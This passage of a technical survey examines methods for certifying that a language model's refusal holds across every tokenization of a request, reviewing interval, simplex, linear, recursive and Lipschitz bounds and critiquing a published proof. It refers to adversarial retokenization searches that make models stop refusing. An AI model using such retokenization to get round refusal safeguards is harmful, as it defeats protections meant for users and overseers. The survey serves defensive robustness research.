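The score is 3 for "big" and 2 for "large". The box lets both coordinates range from 1 to 2, so h1 lies in [2, 4], x1 − x2 in [−1, 1], h2 in [0, 1], and the score in [1, 4]. With a threshold of 1.2, both words pass but the verifier can't prove it. The lower bound of 1 is too low because the last step subtracts the highest h2 from the lowest h1. Only the point (1, 1) gives h1 = 2, and only (2, 1) gives h2 = 1, so no input produces both.

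*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) derives two more rules, which are needed for attention. The smallest and largest possible products of two intervals are among the four products of their endpoints. A softmax weight is largest when its own score is at the top of its range and all other scores are at the bottom of theirs. A verifier can bound the refusal score from below in the same way, by setting the logits of the refusal openers to their lowest values and all other logits to their highest. (A logit is the number from which the model computes a token's probability.) If every logit can move by 1.5 in either direction, the lower bound on the refusal score is 3 below its central value.

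### Synonyms and training against the bound

Jia and colleagues tested two tasks, judging whether a movie review is positive (the IMDB dataset) and whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI). They let an attacker replace each word with any of up to eight similar words. A typical review had 10^31 variants, and the review with the most had 10^271, which is about the number of tokenizations of the abstract in the first section.

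The table shows certified accuracy, the share of test examples for which the verifier proves that the model answers correctly under every substitution. An LSTM is a network that reads text one word at a time.

| Task and model | Ordinary training | Training on random substitutions | Training against the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, averaged word vectors | 0.8% | 3.5% | 68.9% |
| Reviews, convolutional network | 0.1% | 0.3% | 74.2% |
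| Reviews, LSTM | 0.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| Sentence pairs, summed word vectors | 2.3% | 7.7% | 72.7% |
| Sentence pairs, attention model | 1.4% | 1.4% | 72.4% |

For the last column, the developer adds the verifier's bound to the training loss. Training minimizes (1 − κ)f + κB, where f is the ordinary loss on an example, B is the upper bound on its loss under any substitution, and κ sets the balance. The network therefore learns weights that give the right answer and for which interval arithmetic is accurate. The convolutional network's verified accuracy was 74.2%, and a search for harmful substitutions lowered its accuracy to 75.0%, so its true worst-case accuracy lies between those figures. After training on random substitutions, the corresponding limits were 0.3% and 35.2%.

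Such training lowered accuracy on unchanged text, from 89% to 81% for the convolutional network on reviews and from 83% to 79% for the simpler sentence-pair model. Each pass over the training data took two to four times as long. The boxes also had to start small and grow during training. When Jia and colleagues used full-size boxes from the start, certified accuracy for averaged word vectors fell from 68.8% to 46.6%. After training, certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, whereas the search for harmful substitutions took more than three hours.

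The consistency training that Wolf and colleagues used to reduce tokenization failures is closer to training on random substitutions, because it uses sampled tokenizations and never computes a bound. It may therefore remove nearly every failure a search can find and still leave interval bounds useless. To get an interval certificate for refusal, a developer would probably have to train against the bound, and nobody has shown that this works for a large chat model.

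Jia and colleagues also considered giving all similar words the same embedding, which would make the model treat them identically. But any two words linked by a chain of similar words would then share an embedding. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 would have ended up with the same one, including "good", "bad" and "terrible". Re-encoding similarly makes the model treat all tokenizations of a string identically, but it doesn't merge different strings, because each token sequence decodes to only one string.

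### Typos and the simplex

A box around every word allows an attacker to change all of them at once. That is too pessimistic for typos, where the aim is usually to cover only a few. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, used a simplex instead, a shape that grows with the number of changes allowed. Let x₀ be the sequence of embeddings for the original text, let p₁, p₂ and so on be the sequences that differ from it by one substitution, and let δ be the largest number of substitutions allowed. The corners of the simplex are

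x₀ and x₀ + δ(pₘ − x₀) for each m.

Any text with δ substitutions is the average of the δ matching corners, so it lies inside the simplex. The verifier computes the first layer at each corner, takes the lowest and highest value of each neuron, and uses ordinary intervals for the later layers. If ten words can each lower a neuron's value by 1 and the attacker can change three of them, a box allows the value to drop by 10, while the simplex allows a drop of only 3.

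Huang and colleagues used shallow convolutional networks on SST (sentences from movie reviews) and AG News (news stories to sort by topic). Each typo replaced a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. The table gives accuracy on the original text, then accuracy when the model must be right on every permitted variant.

| Task | Changes allowed | Ordinary training | Training against the bound |
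|---|---|---|---|
| SST, typos | 3 | 79.8%, then 10.3% | 74.2%, then 73.1% |
| SST, synonyms | 3 | 84.8%, then 69.8% | 81.7%, then 76.5% |
| AG News, typos | 2 | 89.5%, then 65.1% | 87.6%, then 87.1% |

The second figure in each pair comes from trying every variant, which took up to 1.4 million forward passes for a single sentence. Interval verification took the equivalent of two passes, and on the SST typo model trained against the bound, it certified about as many sentences as exhaustive checking did. Exhaustive checking also found many failures that a search missed. A model trained on adversarial typos kept 74.9% accuracy against a standard attack but only 25.8% when Huang and colleagues tried every variant.

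The simplex doesn't help much with a claim about all tokenizations, which must hold for any number of changes. Suppose a request has 25 places where an attacker can change the tokens independently. Covering every combination requires δ = 25, so each corner scales a single change by 25. If only one change lowers a neuron's value, and by 1, the simplex still allows a drop of 25.

Interval bounds also depend on the embeddings. Huang and colleagues found that, even without special training, the bounds certified up to 33.2% more examples when the word vectors came from a method that places synonyms close together. But the tokens that can start at the same place in a string, such as "c", "cat" and "cats", often have little in common, so a box around their embeddings is likely to be large.

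### Tighter bounds for transformers

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, presented the first verifier for transformers. It bounds each neuron by linear functions of the input instead of fixed numbers, so that related quantities can cancel. In the "big" and "large" example, h1 stays exactly x1 + x2. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2, so h2 is at most (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 and

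score ≥ 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5.

The minimum over the box is 1.5, which is above the threshold of 1.2, so the proof now succeeds. If the verifier checks only the two real embeddings instead of the whole box, the formula gives 3 and 2, and the bound is exact.

Attention is harder to bound because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Shi and colleagues bound a product xy from below with a plane. Since x − ℓₓ and y − ℓᵧ are never negative, neither is their product, and rearranging gives

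xy ≥ ℓᵧ·x + ℓₓ·y − ℓₓℓᵧ.

In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) add a second plane, derived in the same way from the upper limits. If x and y both range from 0 to 2, the first plane is exact at (0, 0) but gives 0 at (2, 2), where the product is 4. The second is exact at (2, 2) but gives −4 at (0, 0). Any weighted average of the two is also a valid bound, so Liu and colleagues search for the weights that give the best final result, much as one trains a network.

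Zonotopes also track how quantities are related, by describing each number as a center plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. The two words can be written as x1 = 1.5 + 0.5e and x2 = 1.5 − 0.5e, where e = −1 gives "big" and e = 1 gives "large". The e terms cancel in x1 + x2, so the sum is always 3. Liu and colleagues credit Bonaert and others with applying a version of this method to transformers in 2021 to make certification faster and more precise.

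Liu and colleagues tested their method on sentiment classifiers with up to six layers and on TinyBERT, a four-layer model. They let the embedding of one word move anywhere within a given distance and looked for the largest distance at which they could prove the answer stayed the same. On the six-layer models, this distance was up to 3.6 times as large as with the bounds of Shi and colleagues. The search for better weights raised the average time on SST from 11 to 974 seconds per task.

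These are among the largest complete language transformers that such methods have certified. The six-layer model's main weight matrices hold about 9.4 million weights, calculated from its stated dimensions. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and about 8 billion weights, and an attacker may be able to change dozens of tokens in a request to it, not just one.

The certified distance also has limited meaning because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the region around a word's embedding may contain few meaningful words. They list tokenization variation among the threats that motivate such certificates, but their certificates hold the number of tokens fixed, so they can't cover splitting or merging tokens.

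### Looseness in deep models

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, tried interval bounds on BERT, a transformer then widely used for classifying text. A shallow convolutional network had a certified accuracy of 83.8% on Yelp reviews and 68.6% on IMDB. The paper lists BERT's result as "N.A." on both because the ranges became too wide to use. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to exponential growth with depth. If each layer made the ranges 1.5 times too wide, they would be about 11 times too wide after six layers, 130 times after 12 and 430,000 times after 32.

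Linear bounds also get looser with depth. Liu and colleagues found that the old and new methods performed about equally on one-layer models but differed more on deeper ones. The older method must therefore lose a good deal of accuracy over six layers, though the comparison doesn't show how far either method is from the true worst case.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) explains part of this loss. A verifier that bounds one operation at a time adds up the worst cases of all the operations, even when no single input produces them together. This affects the curved part of a computation, which is what remains after subtracting its best linear approximation. This kind of bound is 767 times too large for the variance that GPT-2 small computes when it normalizes a vector. For a single layer of operations, choosing better slopes for the linear bounds can't reduce the excess.

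Ataei's method instead bounds all the operations of an attention head (one of the parallel attention units in a layer) together. On the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, tested one at a time, its bounds were typically four to twenty times as tight as standard linear bounds. But they were most accurate when each token's vector moved by less than about 0.4% of its length. With movements of up to 1%, the median gap between the bound and the worst case found by search was 13.5% of the output's full range, and with movements of up to 2% it was 21.2%. Swapping a token for an unrelated one is a far larger change. For example, two vectors of equal length at right angles are 141% of that length apart.

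### Three mismatches with tokenization

A synonym or typo replaces one unit with another and leaves the rest in place. A new tokenization differs in three ways.

The first is length, because all the verifiers above fix the number of input vectors in advance, while "penguin" can be two tokens or seven with the toy tokenizer. Jia and colleagues left insertions and deletions as an open problem, and methods that allow them need a different kind of bound.

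Later tokens also change position, so the verifier has to let the "s" in "cats" vary with its position, even though its text and token ID stay the same. The same applies to the template tokens after the message.

Finally, neighboring token choices depend on each other, because the tokens must cover the string exactly, with no gaps or overlaps. An attacker who starts "cats" with the token "cat" has to continue with "s", whereas one who replaces "big" with "large" can still use any synonym for the next word. A separate box for each position can't represent this dependence.

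### One slot per character

The natural way to adapt interval bounds is to give the model a fixed number of slots. The following construction is untested and doesn't come from any of the works cited here. Each character gets one slot, which holds a token that starts at that character or nothing. The first slot can't be empty, because every tokenization has a token that starts there. (For text with characters such as "é", the slots must correspond to bytes.) For "cats" and the vocabulary {c, a, t, s, at, cat, cats}, the slots are:

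```
slot 1:  c, cat or cats
slot 2:  a, at or empty
slot 3:  t or empty
slot 4:  s or empty
```

Every tokenization now fits into four slots. For example, [c, at, s] becomes [c, at, empty, s]. The verifier can draw a box around the possible contents of each slot and apply the methods above. Since the boxes cover every tokenization, the result is sound.

However, the slots allow 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations, and only four of them spell "cats". The rest have gaps or overlaps, such as "cat" followed by "at". With the toy tokenizer, only 22 of the 1,728 combinations for "penguin" are tokenizations of the word.

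Take the token weights from the previous section, where "cat" has weight 2, "cats" has weight 3 and every other token has weight 1. The lowest value in each slot is

```
slot 1:  1   (c)
slot 2:  0   (empty)
slot 3:  0   (empty)
slot 4:  0   (empty)
total:   1
```

The bound is 1, but the true minimum, given by the shortest path through the tokenization graph, is 3. With a threshold of 2, the model refuses every tokenization, but the verifier can't certify that it does. Better arithmetic wouldn't raise the bound, because 1 is the exact minimum over the 36 combinations. That minimum comes from "c" followed by three empty slots, which spells only "c". The gap can grow with the length of the string, because the verifier allows every slot after the first to be empty.

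### Empty slots in a transformer

An empty slot must have no effect on the model, so the verifier has to mask it by setting its attention weight to zero. Filling the slot with zeros isn't enough, because a key vector of zeros gives an attention score of 0, which the softmax turns into e⁰ = 1 before dividing by the total. Any optional slot may be empty, so the verifier must let its weight before the division range from zero to its maximum.

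This makes the attention bounds much looser. Suppose a 100-byte request sits among 20 template tokens and all attention scores are equal. The weight on one optional slot is largest when all the other optional slots are empty, which leaves 22 tokens and gives a bound of 1/22. The separate maximums for all 100 slots add up to about 4.5, although attention weights can't total more than 1. A verifier can avoid this particular error by bounding the weights together. Ataei describes a fast method for this, which handled a million keys in 1.4 seconds once their score ranges were known.

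Positions are harder to handle. With tokens of up to 16 bytes, a token that starts after 50 bytes can have anywhere from 4 to 50 tokens of the message before it. Llama and many other models encode position by rotating pairs of coordinates in the query and key vectors by an angle proportional to the token's position. The fastest pair turns by one radian per position, so the 47 possible positions spread around the whole circle. If that pair starts as (3, 4), its length is 5, so a box that contains all the rotations must let both coordinates range from about −5 to 5. The box loses nearly all information about the pair's direction, even if the token in the slot is known exactly, though less is lost for pairs that rotate more slowly.

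### Cutting the graph into cases

A verifier can rule out impossible combinations with branch and bound, by splitting the tokenizations into cases. Splitting "cats" by its first token gives three cases:

| First token | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | a or at | t or empty | s | 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 3 |
| cat | empty | empty | s | 2 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 3 |
| cats | empty | empty | empty | 3 |

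The lowest of the three bounds is 3, which is exact. Only six combinations remain, and four of them are real. The method works because the graph shows which slots must be full or empty in each case. For instance, after "c", every path passes through the point before "s".

A long string needs cuts along its whole length, and the numbers of cases multiply. At the average rate in the previous section, five characters have about ten tokenizations, so separating every tokenization would take about 100 cases for ten characters and 10^20 for a sentence of 100. Branch and bound can stop earlier, but it saves time only if each case covers many tokenizations. If a verifier takes ten seconds per case and the model can score 1,000 tokenizations per second, a case must cover more than 10,000 tokenizations to be faster than trying them all.

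Ataei's experiments show that splitting can work well on a small scale. For five tokens whose vectors could move by 1%, using 24 solver runs per head reduced the median gap between the bound and the best value found by search from 8.7% to 2.0% of the output's range. A run took a median of 22 seconds, so 24 runs take about nine minutes for one head, and GPT-2 small has 144 heads.

### Searching the graph with linear bounds

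Linear bounds can enforce the tiling rule without splitting, though none of the works cited here uses them this way. The method of Shi and colleagues produces a lower bound that is a constant plus a linear function of the input embeddings, so each token in a slot, and each empty slot, contributes a fixed amount to the bound. The verifier can use these amounts as distances on the tokenization graph and find the lowest total with a shortest-path search. For "cats" with the weights above, this gives 3 in a single case. For models that encode position by adding a vector to each token's embedding, the verifier can also count the tokens on each path to add the right vector.

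The same search can tighten the range of every intermediate neuron, because each range also comes from a linear function of the input. The search takes little compute compared with propagating the bounds. However, it can't make the linear bounds themselves more accurate, and in a deep transformer they may be so loose that removing impossible combinations makes no practical difference.

For one attention head in the first layer, the graph can even give the exact worst case. Ataei shows how to find it when each token comes from its own list of candidates. A head's output in a given direction is a weighted average of the tokens' values, Σeˢh / Σeˢ, where s is a token's attention score and h is its value. This average is below a number λ exactly when

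Σ eˢ(h − λ) < 0.

When the query is fixed, as it is for the last template token, each term depends on only one token, so the verifier can choose the lowest term from each list. To cover tokenizations instead, the verifier can use the terms as edge lengths in the graph and find the shortest path.

For example, let all the scores in "cats" be 0, let c, t and s have value 4, and let a have value 1, at 3, cat 5 and cats 6. Leave out the template tokens for simplicity. To test whether any tokenization has an average below 3, the verifier subtracts 3 from each value and adds up the results:

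```
[c, a, t, s]    1 − 2 + 1 + 1 = 1
[c, at, s]      1 + 0 + 1     = 2
[cat, s]        2 + 1         = 3
[cats]          3             = 3
```

No total is negative, so no average is below 3. Treating the slots as independent would give a false alarm, since "c", "a" and two empty slots add up to −1. Repeating the test with other values of λ can bring the verifier arbitrarily close to the true minimum of 3.25. In models that rotate their queries and keys, an attention score depends on the distance between the two tokens, so the search must also track how many tokens follow each one.

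Replacing the lists with boxes makes the exact problem harder. Ataei proves that finding a single head's worst case is NP-hard when the query and one other token both vary in boxes. With lists, it takes polynomial time even if the query varies. A verifier that encloses tokens in boxes at the first layer therefore discards information that would have made that layer easier to bound exactly.

The exact method doesn't extend to the second layer. There, the vector for the "s" in "cats" depends on the path before it, so its edge no longer has a single distance. The verifier would have to return to intervals or linear bounds for the remaining 31 layers of a model like Llama 3.1 8B.

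## Bounds by edit distance and by recursion over the string

The slot construction in the previous section gave the model a fixed number of inputs, and the empty slots made its bounds loose. Two other deterministic methods let the input change length, so they need no empty slots. The first follows a recurrent network along the string and merges the internal states that different edits can produce. The second bounds how much a single insertion, deletion or replacement can change the score, then multiplies that bound by the number of edits. Researchers developed both for small text classifiers. The first extends naturally to tokenizations but not to transformers. A theorem from April 2026 applies the second idea to tokenizations and a one-layer transformer, but its proof has gaps.

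### Rules for editing a string

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, introduced a small language for describing edits. Each rule has a pattern that matches pieces of text, a function that lists their possible replacements, and a limit δ on how many times the rule may apply. For example, a rule that deletes up to two stop words can turn "They are at school" into "They at school", "They are school" or "They school", or leave it unchanged. Several rules can apply to one string if the pieces they change don't overlap.

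The 2020 method trains networks to withstand such edits but can't certify that a network withstands edits that change the string's length. It computes interval bounds only for edits that preserve the length, such as swapping two letters. For deletions and insertions, it only searches for damaging examples and adds them to the training data.

A year later, the same researchers found a way to certify robustness to both kinds of edit for LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time. Their method, ARC (abstract recursive certification), appears in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021).

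### Merging hidden states

An LSTM updates its state, a fixed-size vector, after each word. Each new state depends only on the previous state and the current word, so two edited strings that begin with the same words share the states for those words, and a program has to compute them only once.

Suppose an attacker may delete one stop word from "to the movie" and may replace "movie" with "film" or "movies". ARC works through the original text from left to right. At each point, and for each number of edits used so far, it keeps the set of states the network could be in. After "to the" with one deletion used, the set has two members, the state after reading only "to" and the state after reading only "the". Each new set combines two sources:

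```
states before the next word, extended by that word unchanged
states before an edited piece, with one edit fewer,
    extended by each permitted replacement
```

This recursion is exact, but the sets can still grow exponentially. ARC therefore encloses each set in a box and propagates the box through the LSTM with interval arithmetic. If one coordinate of the state lies between 1 and 2 for some strings and between 10 and 12 for others, the merged range is 1 to 12, which includes values such as 5 that no edited string produces. The method is sound because the final box contains every state the network can end in. For a fixed set of rules, the number of LSTM steps grows linearly with the length of the text.

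The table shows results for an LSTM that classifies sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative. Each kind of edit can occur up to twice. The last two columns give the share of sentences that ARC certifies and the share that the network classifies correctly under every permitted edit, as determined by an exhaustive check.

| Edits | Training | Accuracy on original text | Certified | Exhaustive |
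|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete stop words, swap synonyms | Ordinary | 84.6% | 4.6% | 68.9% |
| Delete stop words, swap synonyms | Against the bound | 82.5% | 72.5% | 77.0% |
| Duplicate words, swap synonyms | Ordinary | 84.6% | 0.5% | 55.1% |
| Duplicate words, swap synonyms | Against the bound | 80.2% | 55.4% | 64.0% |
| Delete stop words, duplicate words | Ordinary | 84.6% | 1.2% | 65.2% |
| Delete stop words, duplicate words | Against the bound | 82.6% | 69.4% | 74.6% |

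The ordinary network is fairly robust, but ARC can prove almost none of that robustness. As with synonyms, the developer has to train the network against the bound. A comparison with POPQORN, an older and slower verifier for recurrent networks, also suggests that ARC needs this training. On the first 100 sentences, with up to three synonym swaps, POPQORN certified 28% for an ordinary network and ARC 5%. On a network trained with ARC, ARC certified 67% and POPQORN 22%, though POPQORN crashed on 45% of the sentences. ARC took 0.17 seconds per sentence and POPQORN 12.7 minutes.

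The bounds get looser as the attacker gets more edits. Zhang and colleagues varied how many duplications and synonym swaps the network trained against both had to withstand. The share of the test set that ARC certified was 3.6 percentage points below the share certified by exhaustive checking with one of each edit, 8.6 points below with two, and 12.4 points below with three. With five of each, a sentence could have about 10^10 variants, too many to check exhaustively, and ARC still certified 41.7% of the test set.

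### Running the recursion over the tokenization graph

Editing rules can describe retokenization, for example by replacing the token "enguin" with "en" and "guin", but each rule has to match every canonical token it changes. The tokenization [peng, uin] needs a rule that matches both "p" and "enguin", because "peng" crosses the boundary between them. If the new tokens cross every boundary in a request, a single rule has to match the whole request.

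The tokenization graph avoids this problem. None of the works cited here runs ARC's recursion on it, but the change is small. Let H(i) be a box that contains every state the network can be in when it has read the string up to position i. The program starts with the state before the message and calculates

H(i) = the smallest box containing LSTM(v, H(j)) for every edge from j to i with token v.

Every path to position i arrives by one of these edges, so H(i) covers all of them. The paths have no empty slots, gaps or overlaps. Because the certificate covers every tokenization, the program doesn't need to count edits. It evaluates the LSTM once per edge, which is at most about 20,000 times for the abstract with more than 10^267 tokenizations. After the last position, it passes the final box through the template tokens and computes the lowest possible refusal score.

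Take "cats" again, with weight 2 for "cat", 3 for "cats" and 1 for every other token, and suppose that the network's state is simply the total weight so far:

```
H(0) = [0, 0]
H(1) = [1, 1]                                      after c
H(2) = [2, 2]                                      after a
H(3) = merge of [3, 3], [2, 2] and [2, 2] = [2, 3] after t, at or cat
H(4) = merge of [3, 4] and [3, 3]         = [3, 4] after s or cats
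```

The lower bound is 3, the true minimum. One box per slot gave a bound of only 1 for the same weights.

### Where merging loses tightness

Merging loses nothing in this example because the state is a single number and a lower total is always worse. A real LSTM has hundreds of coordinates, and a box forgets which values occur together. Suppose the state also counts the tokens, and the score is twice the total weight minus the number of tokens:

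| Tokenization | Weight | Tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| [c, a, t, s] | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| [c, at, s] | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| [cat, s] | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| [cats] | 3 | 1 | 5 |

The final box allows any weight from 3 to 4 with any count from 1 to 4. Its worst corner combines a weight of 3 with four tokens, which no tokenization does, and scores 2 × 3 − 4 = 2. With a threshold of 2, the true margin is 1, but the verifier can't certify it.

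Keeping more boxes at each position reduces this loss. If the program keeps a separate box for each number of tokens read so far, the bound in the example rises to 3, because "cats" has only one tokenization of each length. ARC similarly separates states by the edits used so far. For a 100-byte request, separating by token count requires up to 100 boxes per position instead of one, which still takes little compute. But a long request has very many tokenizations of the same length, and each box still has to enclose all of them.

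A longer string also requires more merges. The ARC experiments allowed only a few edits per sentence, and the bounds were already 12.4 points too pessimistic with three edits of each kind. An attacker who chooses the tokenization can change it throughout the string, so the program merges states at almost every byte, and the looseness of each box carries over to later ones. A developer could train a recurrent model against this bound, as Zhang and colleagues did with theirs, but their results don't show how tight it would be after 100 merges.

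### Why a transformer has no state to merge

After the first three characters of "cats", an LSTM's state is the same size whether it has read [c, a, t], [c, at] or [cat]. A transformer has three vectors per layer in the first case, two in the second and one in the third. No single box can enclose lists of different lengths, and padding them to equal length brings back the empty slots.

The model must keep these vectors because every later token attends to them with its own query. For one known query, two running sums are enough to compute the attention average, which is why the shortest-path method could handle a single head in the first layer. But the sums depend on the query, so a token with a different query can't reuse them.

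ARC can handle a more limited form of attention, in which a classifier runs an LSTM first and then averages its states with attention. Zhang and colleagues keep one box for each time step, including states from the middle of an edit. For instance, if a rule swaps "to" and "the", the LSTM passes through a state in which it has read only "the" of the two words, and attention can read that state too. This works because the LSTM computes its states before attention reads them, whereas in a transformer, attention itself produces the vectors that the next layer reads.

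Some language models, such as Mamba, do have a state of fixed size, and the graph recursion would apply to Mamba in principle. Certifying refusal over all tokenizations might therefore be easier with such a model, if training can keep its boxes small.

### Lipschitz constants for edits

The second method starts from one string and asks how quickly the score can fall as edits accumulate. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. If g is the margin of the correct class over a rival, a Lipschitz constant for g is a number G such that, for all strings S and S′,

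|g(S) − g(S′)| ≤ G · distance(S, S′).

One edit can then lower the margin by at most G, and k edits by at most kG. The certified radius is the margin divided by G, rounded down. If the margin is 5 and G is 2, the classification survives any two edits. (If the quotient is a whole number, one should subtract 1, since that many edits could bring the margin down to exactly zero.)

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, calculate such a constant for convolutional networks, in a method called LipsLev. They find a constant for each layer and multiply them. Levenshtein distance applies only to symbols, so between layers they use a version for sequences of vectors, in which inserting or deleting a vector costs its length and replacing it costs the distance between the two vectors. The layers then contribute as follows:

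- The embedding layer's constant is the largest length of any character's vector or the largest distance between two of them, whichever is greater. An edit can do no more than add, remove or exchange one such vector.
- A convolution combines each group of q neighboring vectors, using one weight matrix for each place in the group. Every input vector passes through each matrix once, so the constant is the sum of the q matrices' norms. (A matrix's norm is the most by which it can stretch a vector.)
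- ReLU never increases a distance, so its constant is 1.
- The network adds up the vectors of the last layer and compares two classes, which contributes the size of the difference between their weight vectors.

An insertion shifts all the later characters, but the shift itself does not change the output, because a convolution applies the same filters at every position and the final sum does not depend on order.

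The constant is far too large in a normally trained network. On movie-review sentences, one such network had 87.2% accuracy, a constant of 129.1 and no certified examples. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer by its own constant during training, which keeps the whole network's constant at or below 1. Accuracy fell to 66.6%, and they could certify 7.2% of the sentences at distance 1.

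The main results are for AG News, where the network sorts news stories by topic. The best version classified 74.80% of the original stories correctly. LipsLev certified 38.80% of stories at distance 1 and 13.93% at distance 2. Checking every possible single edit, up to 85,686 variants of one story, showed that 62.07% of stories withstood any one edit, so LipsLev missed more than a third of the robust stories. At distance 2, 46.47% were still classified correctly after a search for harmful edits, which is an upper limit on the true figure. But LipsLev needs only one forward pass and took about 0.01 seconds per story, compared with 29 seconds for the exhaustive check at distance 1.

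These are convolutional classifiers that read single characters. Most have one convolutional layer, and both ordinary and certified accuracy fell when Abad Rocamora and colleagues added more. They name tokenizers and transformers as the main obstacles to certifying modern models. Tokenizers complicate certification against typos because changing one letter can change several tokens in a way that is hard to bound. Certified refusal avoids this problem because the attacker chooses the tokens directly and the verifier can measure distance between token sequences. Transformers are a harder problem because ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. A verifier therefore has to restrict the inputs or change the model.

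A Lipschitz constant would guarantee a limit on the effect of one change anywhere in the prompt, which queries alone can't do. But that limit has to allow for the most damaging change, and among the single-token splits that Wolf and colleagues tried, the worst did about 37 times as much damage as the median.

### Distance between two tokenizations

Steger and colleagues use an edit distance in which inserting a token costs 1 and deleting one is free. The distance is therefore the number of tokens in the new sequence that are not kept from the old one. The tokenization [peng, uin] is at distance 2 from [p, enguin] because both its tokens are new. The tokenization into seven single letters is at distance 6 because only "p" is kept.

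This distance depends on direction. The distance from [cats] to [cat, s] is 2, but the distance back is 1. It also differs from depth, which is 0 for [peng, uin]. But a tokenization at distance k from the canonical one has depth at most k, since every additional token is an insertion.

The searches that found tokenization failures use the same distance. At each step, they check the tokenizations within distance 2 of the current one and move to the most damaging. A certificate of radius 2 around the canonical tokenization would rule out success at the first step, but not at later ones.

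### The square-root bound

The theorem of Steger and colleagues concerns a transformer with one layer. It assumes that the activation functions never increase distances and that the embeddings are bounded, for example with every coordinate between 0 and 1. It defines the model's risk as the largest change in output over all tokenizations within distance k, averaged over input strings, and states that this risk is at most

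γ = √2 · ‖W‖ · (d/(d − 1))² · C₁ · C₂ · √k.

Here W is the embedding matrix, ‖W‖ is its norm and d is the dimension of the token vectors. The constants C₁ and C₂ come from the norms of the other weights, with H attention heads:

```
C1 = 1 + ‖W_O‖ · √H · max over heads of ‖W_V‖ · (4·‖W_Q‖·‖W_K‖ / √(d/H) + 1)
C2 = (1 + ‖W_FFN‖) · ‖W_out‖
```

W_Q, W_K and W_V produce a head's queries, keys and values, and W_O combines the heads. W_FFN belongs to the feed-forward part of the layer, and W_out produces the final output.

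An average over strings can't certify a particular request, but the proof is meant to bound the change for every pair of tokenizations, which would be enough. A square-root bound would also make the certified radius grow faster with the margin. If k changes could lower the refusal score by at most A√k, refusal would hold for every k below (margin/A)², so doubling the margin would quadruple the radius, whereas in LipsLev it only doubles it.

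### Checking the proof

The proof first bounds how far the embeddings can move. It represents a tokenization as a matrix with one column per token and a single 1 in each column marking the token's ID. Replacing one token changes one column by a distance of √2. If k columns change, the matrices differ by at most √(2k). The embedding matrix W stretches this distance by a factor of at most ‖W‖, so the embeddings move by at most ‖W‖√(2k).

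This count is correct when k tokens change and all the others stay in the same columns, as in the move from [p, enguin] to [peng, uin]. But most retokenizations change the number of tokens. The matrices then have different widths, so the proof can't subtract one from the other. Adding an empty column to the shorter one doesn't repair the argument, as the change from [cat, s] to [c, at, s] shows:

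```
column           1        2        3
before           cat      s        (empty)
after            c        at       s
squared change   2        2        1
```

The two sequences are at distance 2, so the proof bounds their difference by √4 = 2. The actual difference is √5, or about 2.24, because "s" has moved to another column. The error grows with the length of the prompt because the number of columns that change depends on both k and how much text follows the split. Splitting the first of eight different tokens gives a difference of √17, or about 4.1, but the proof's bound is still 2.

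LipsLev avoids this problem with a distance that aligns the sequences before comparing them. Extending this approach to a transformer would take more work, because the positions of later tokens change and the model uses those positions.

A second problem is in the constant C₁. In the last part of the proof, the term with W_Q and W_K includes a factor of n, the number of tokens, but the theorem omits it. With 100 tokens, that term should be 100 times as large as the theorem states. The missing factor also makes the bound grow faster than √k, because larger values of k allow longer sequences. *Pool Me Wisely* (2025), which the proof cites for this step, has a related lemma for a different form of attention. Its constant also grows with n and depends on whether the model sums its output vectors, averages them or uses only the last.

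The factor (d/(d − 1))² is also questionable. It appears to represent the layer's normalization steps and is almost exactly 1 for any realistic d, but normalization usually divides a vector by the spread of its coordinates, which can greatly enlarge small differences. With two coordinates, for example, normalization turns (0.6, 0.4) into (1, −1) and (0.4, 0.6) into (−1, 1). The distance between them grows tenfold, whereas d/(d − 1) is only 2. The factor would be safe for a normalization step that subtracts the mean without dividing by the spread.

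Because of these gaps, the theorem can't support a certificate over tokenizations of different lengths, though they don't rule out a bound of this form.

### What the bound would certify

The theorem and its proof don't include a value of γ for any trained model. Steger and colleagues instead measured how far a model's internal vectors move across 50 random tokenizations of each word in a set of common words. The vectors moved less in models trained on random tokenizations. These measurements are averages over samples, so they don't limit the worst case. The formula doesn't explain why the vectors moved less, because it depends on training only through the sizes of the weights.

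The smallest model in the study has d = 512 and 16 heads, which is enough for a rough estimate of γ. If every norm in the formula is 1, a generous assumption, then C₁ is about 7.8, C₂ is 2, and γ is about 22√k, or 31 when k is 2. A change of that size in the model's logits can move the refusal score by up to 44. To certify refusal at radius 2 with a threshold of 0, the model would therefore need a canonical score above 44, which means a chance of less than one in 10^19 that the reply begins with anything but a refusal opener. With the missing factor restored and n = 10, γ rises to about 134.

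That figure is for one layer, and the model has eight. Multiplying by C₁C₂ once for each layer, as LipsLev does with its constants, gives about 3.6 billion even without the factor of n. A developer could train a transformer to have small constants, but LipsLev lost 20 points of accuracy with a single convolutional layer, which suggests that the transformer would also lose a lot of accuracy.

### How many tokenizations a small radius covers

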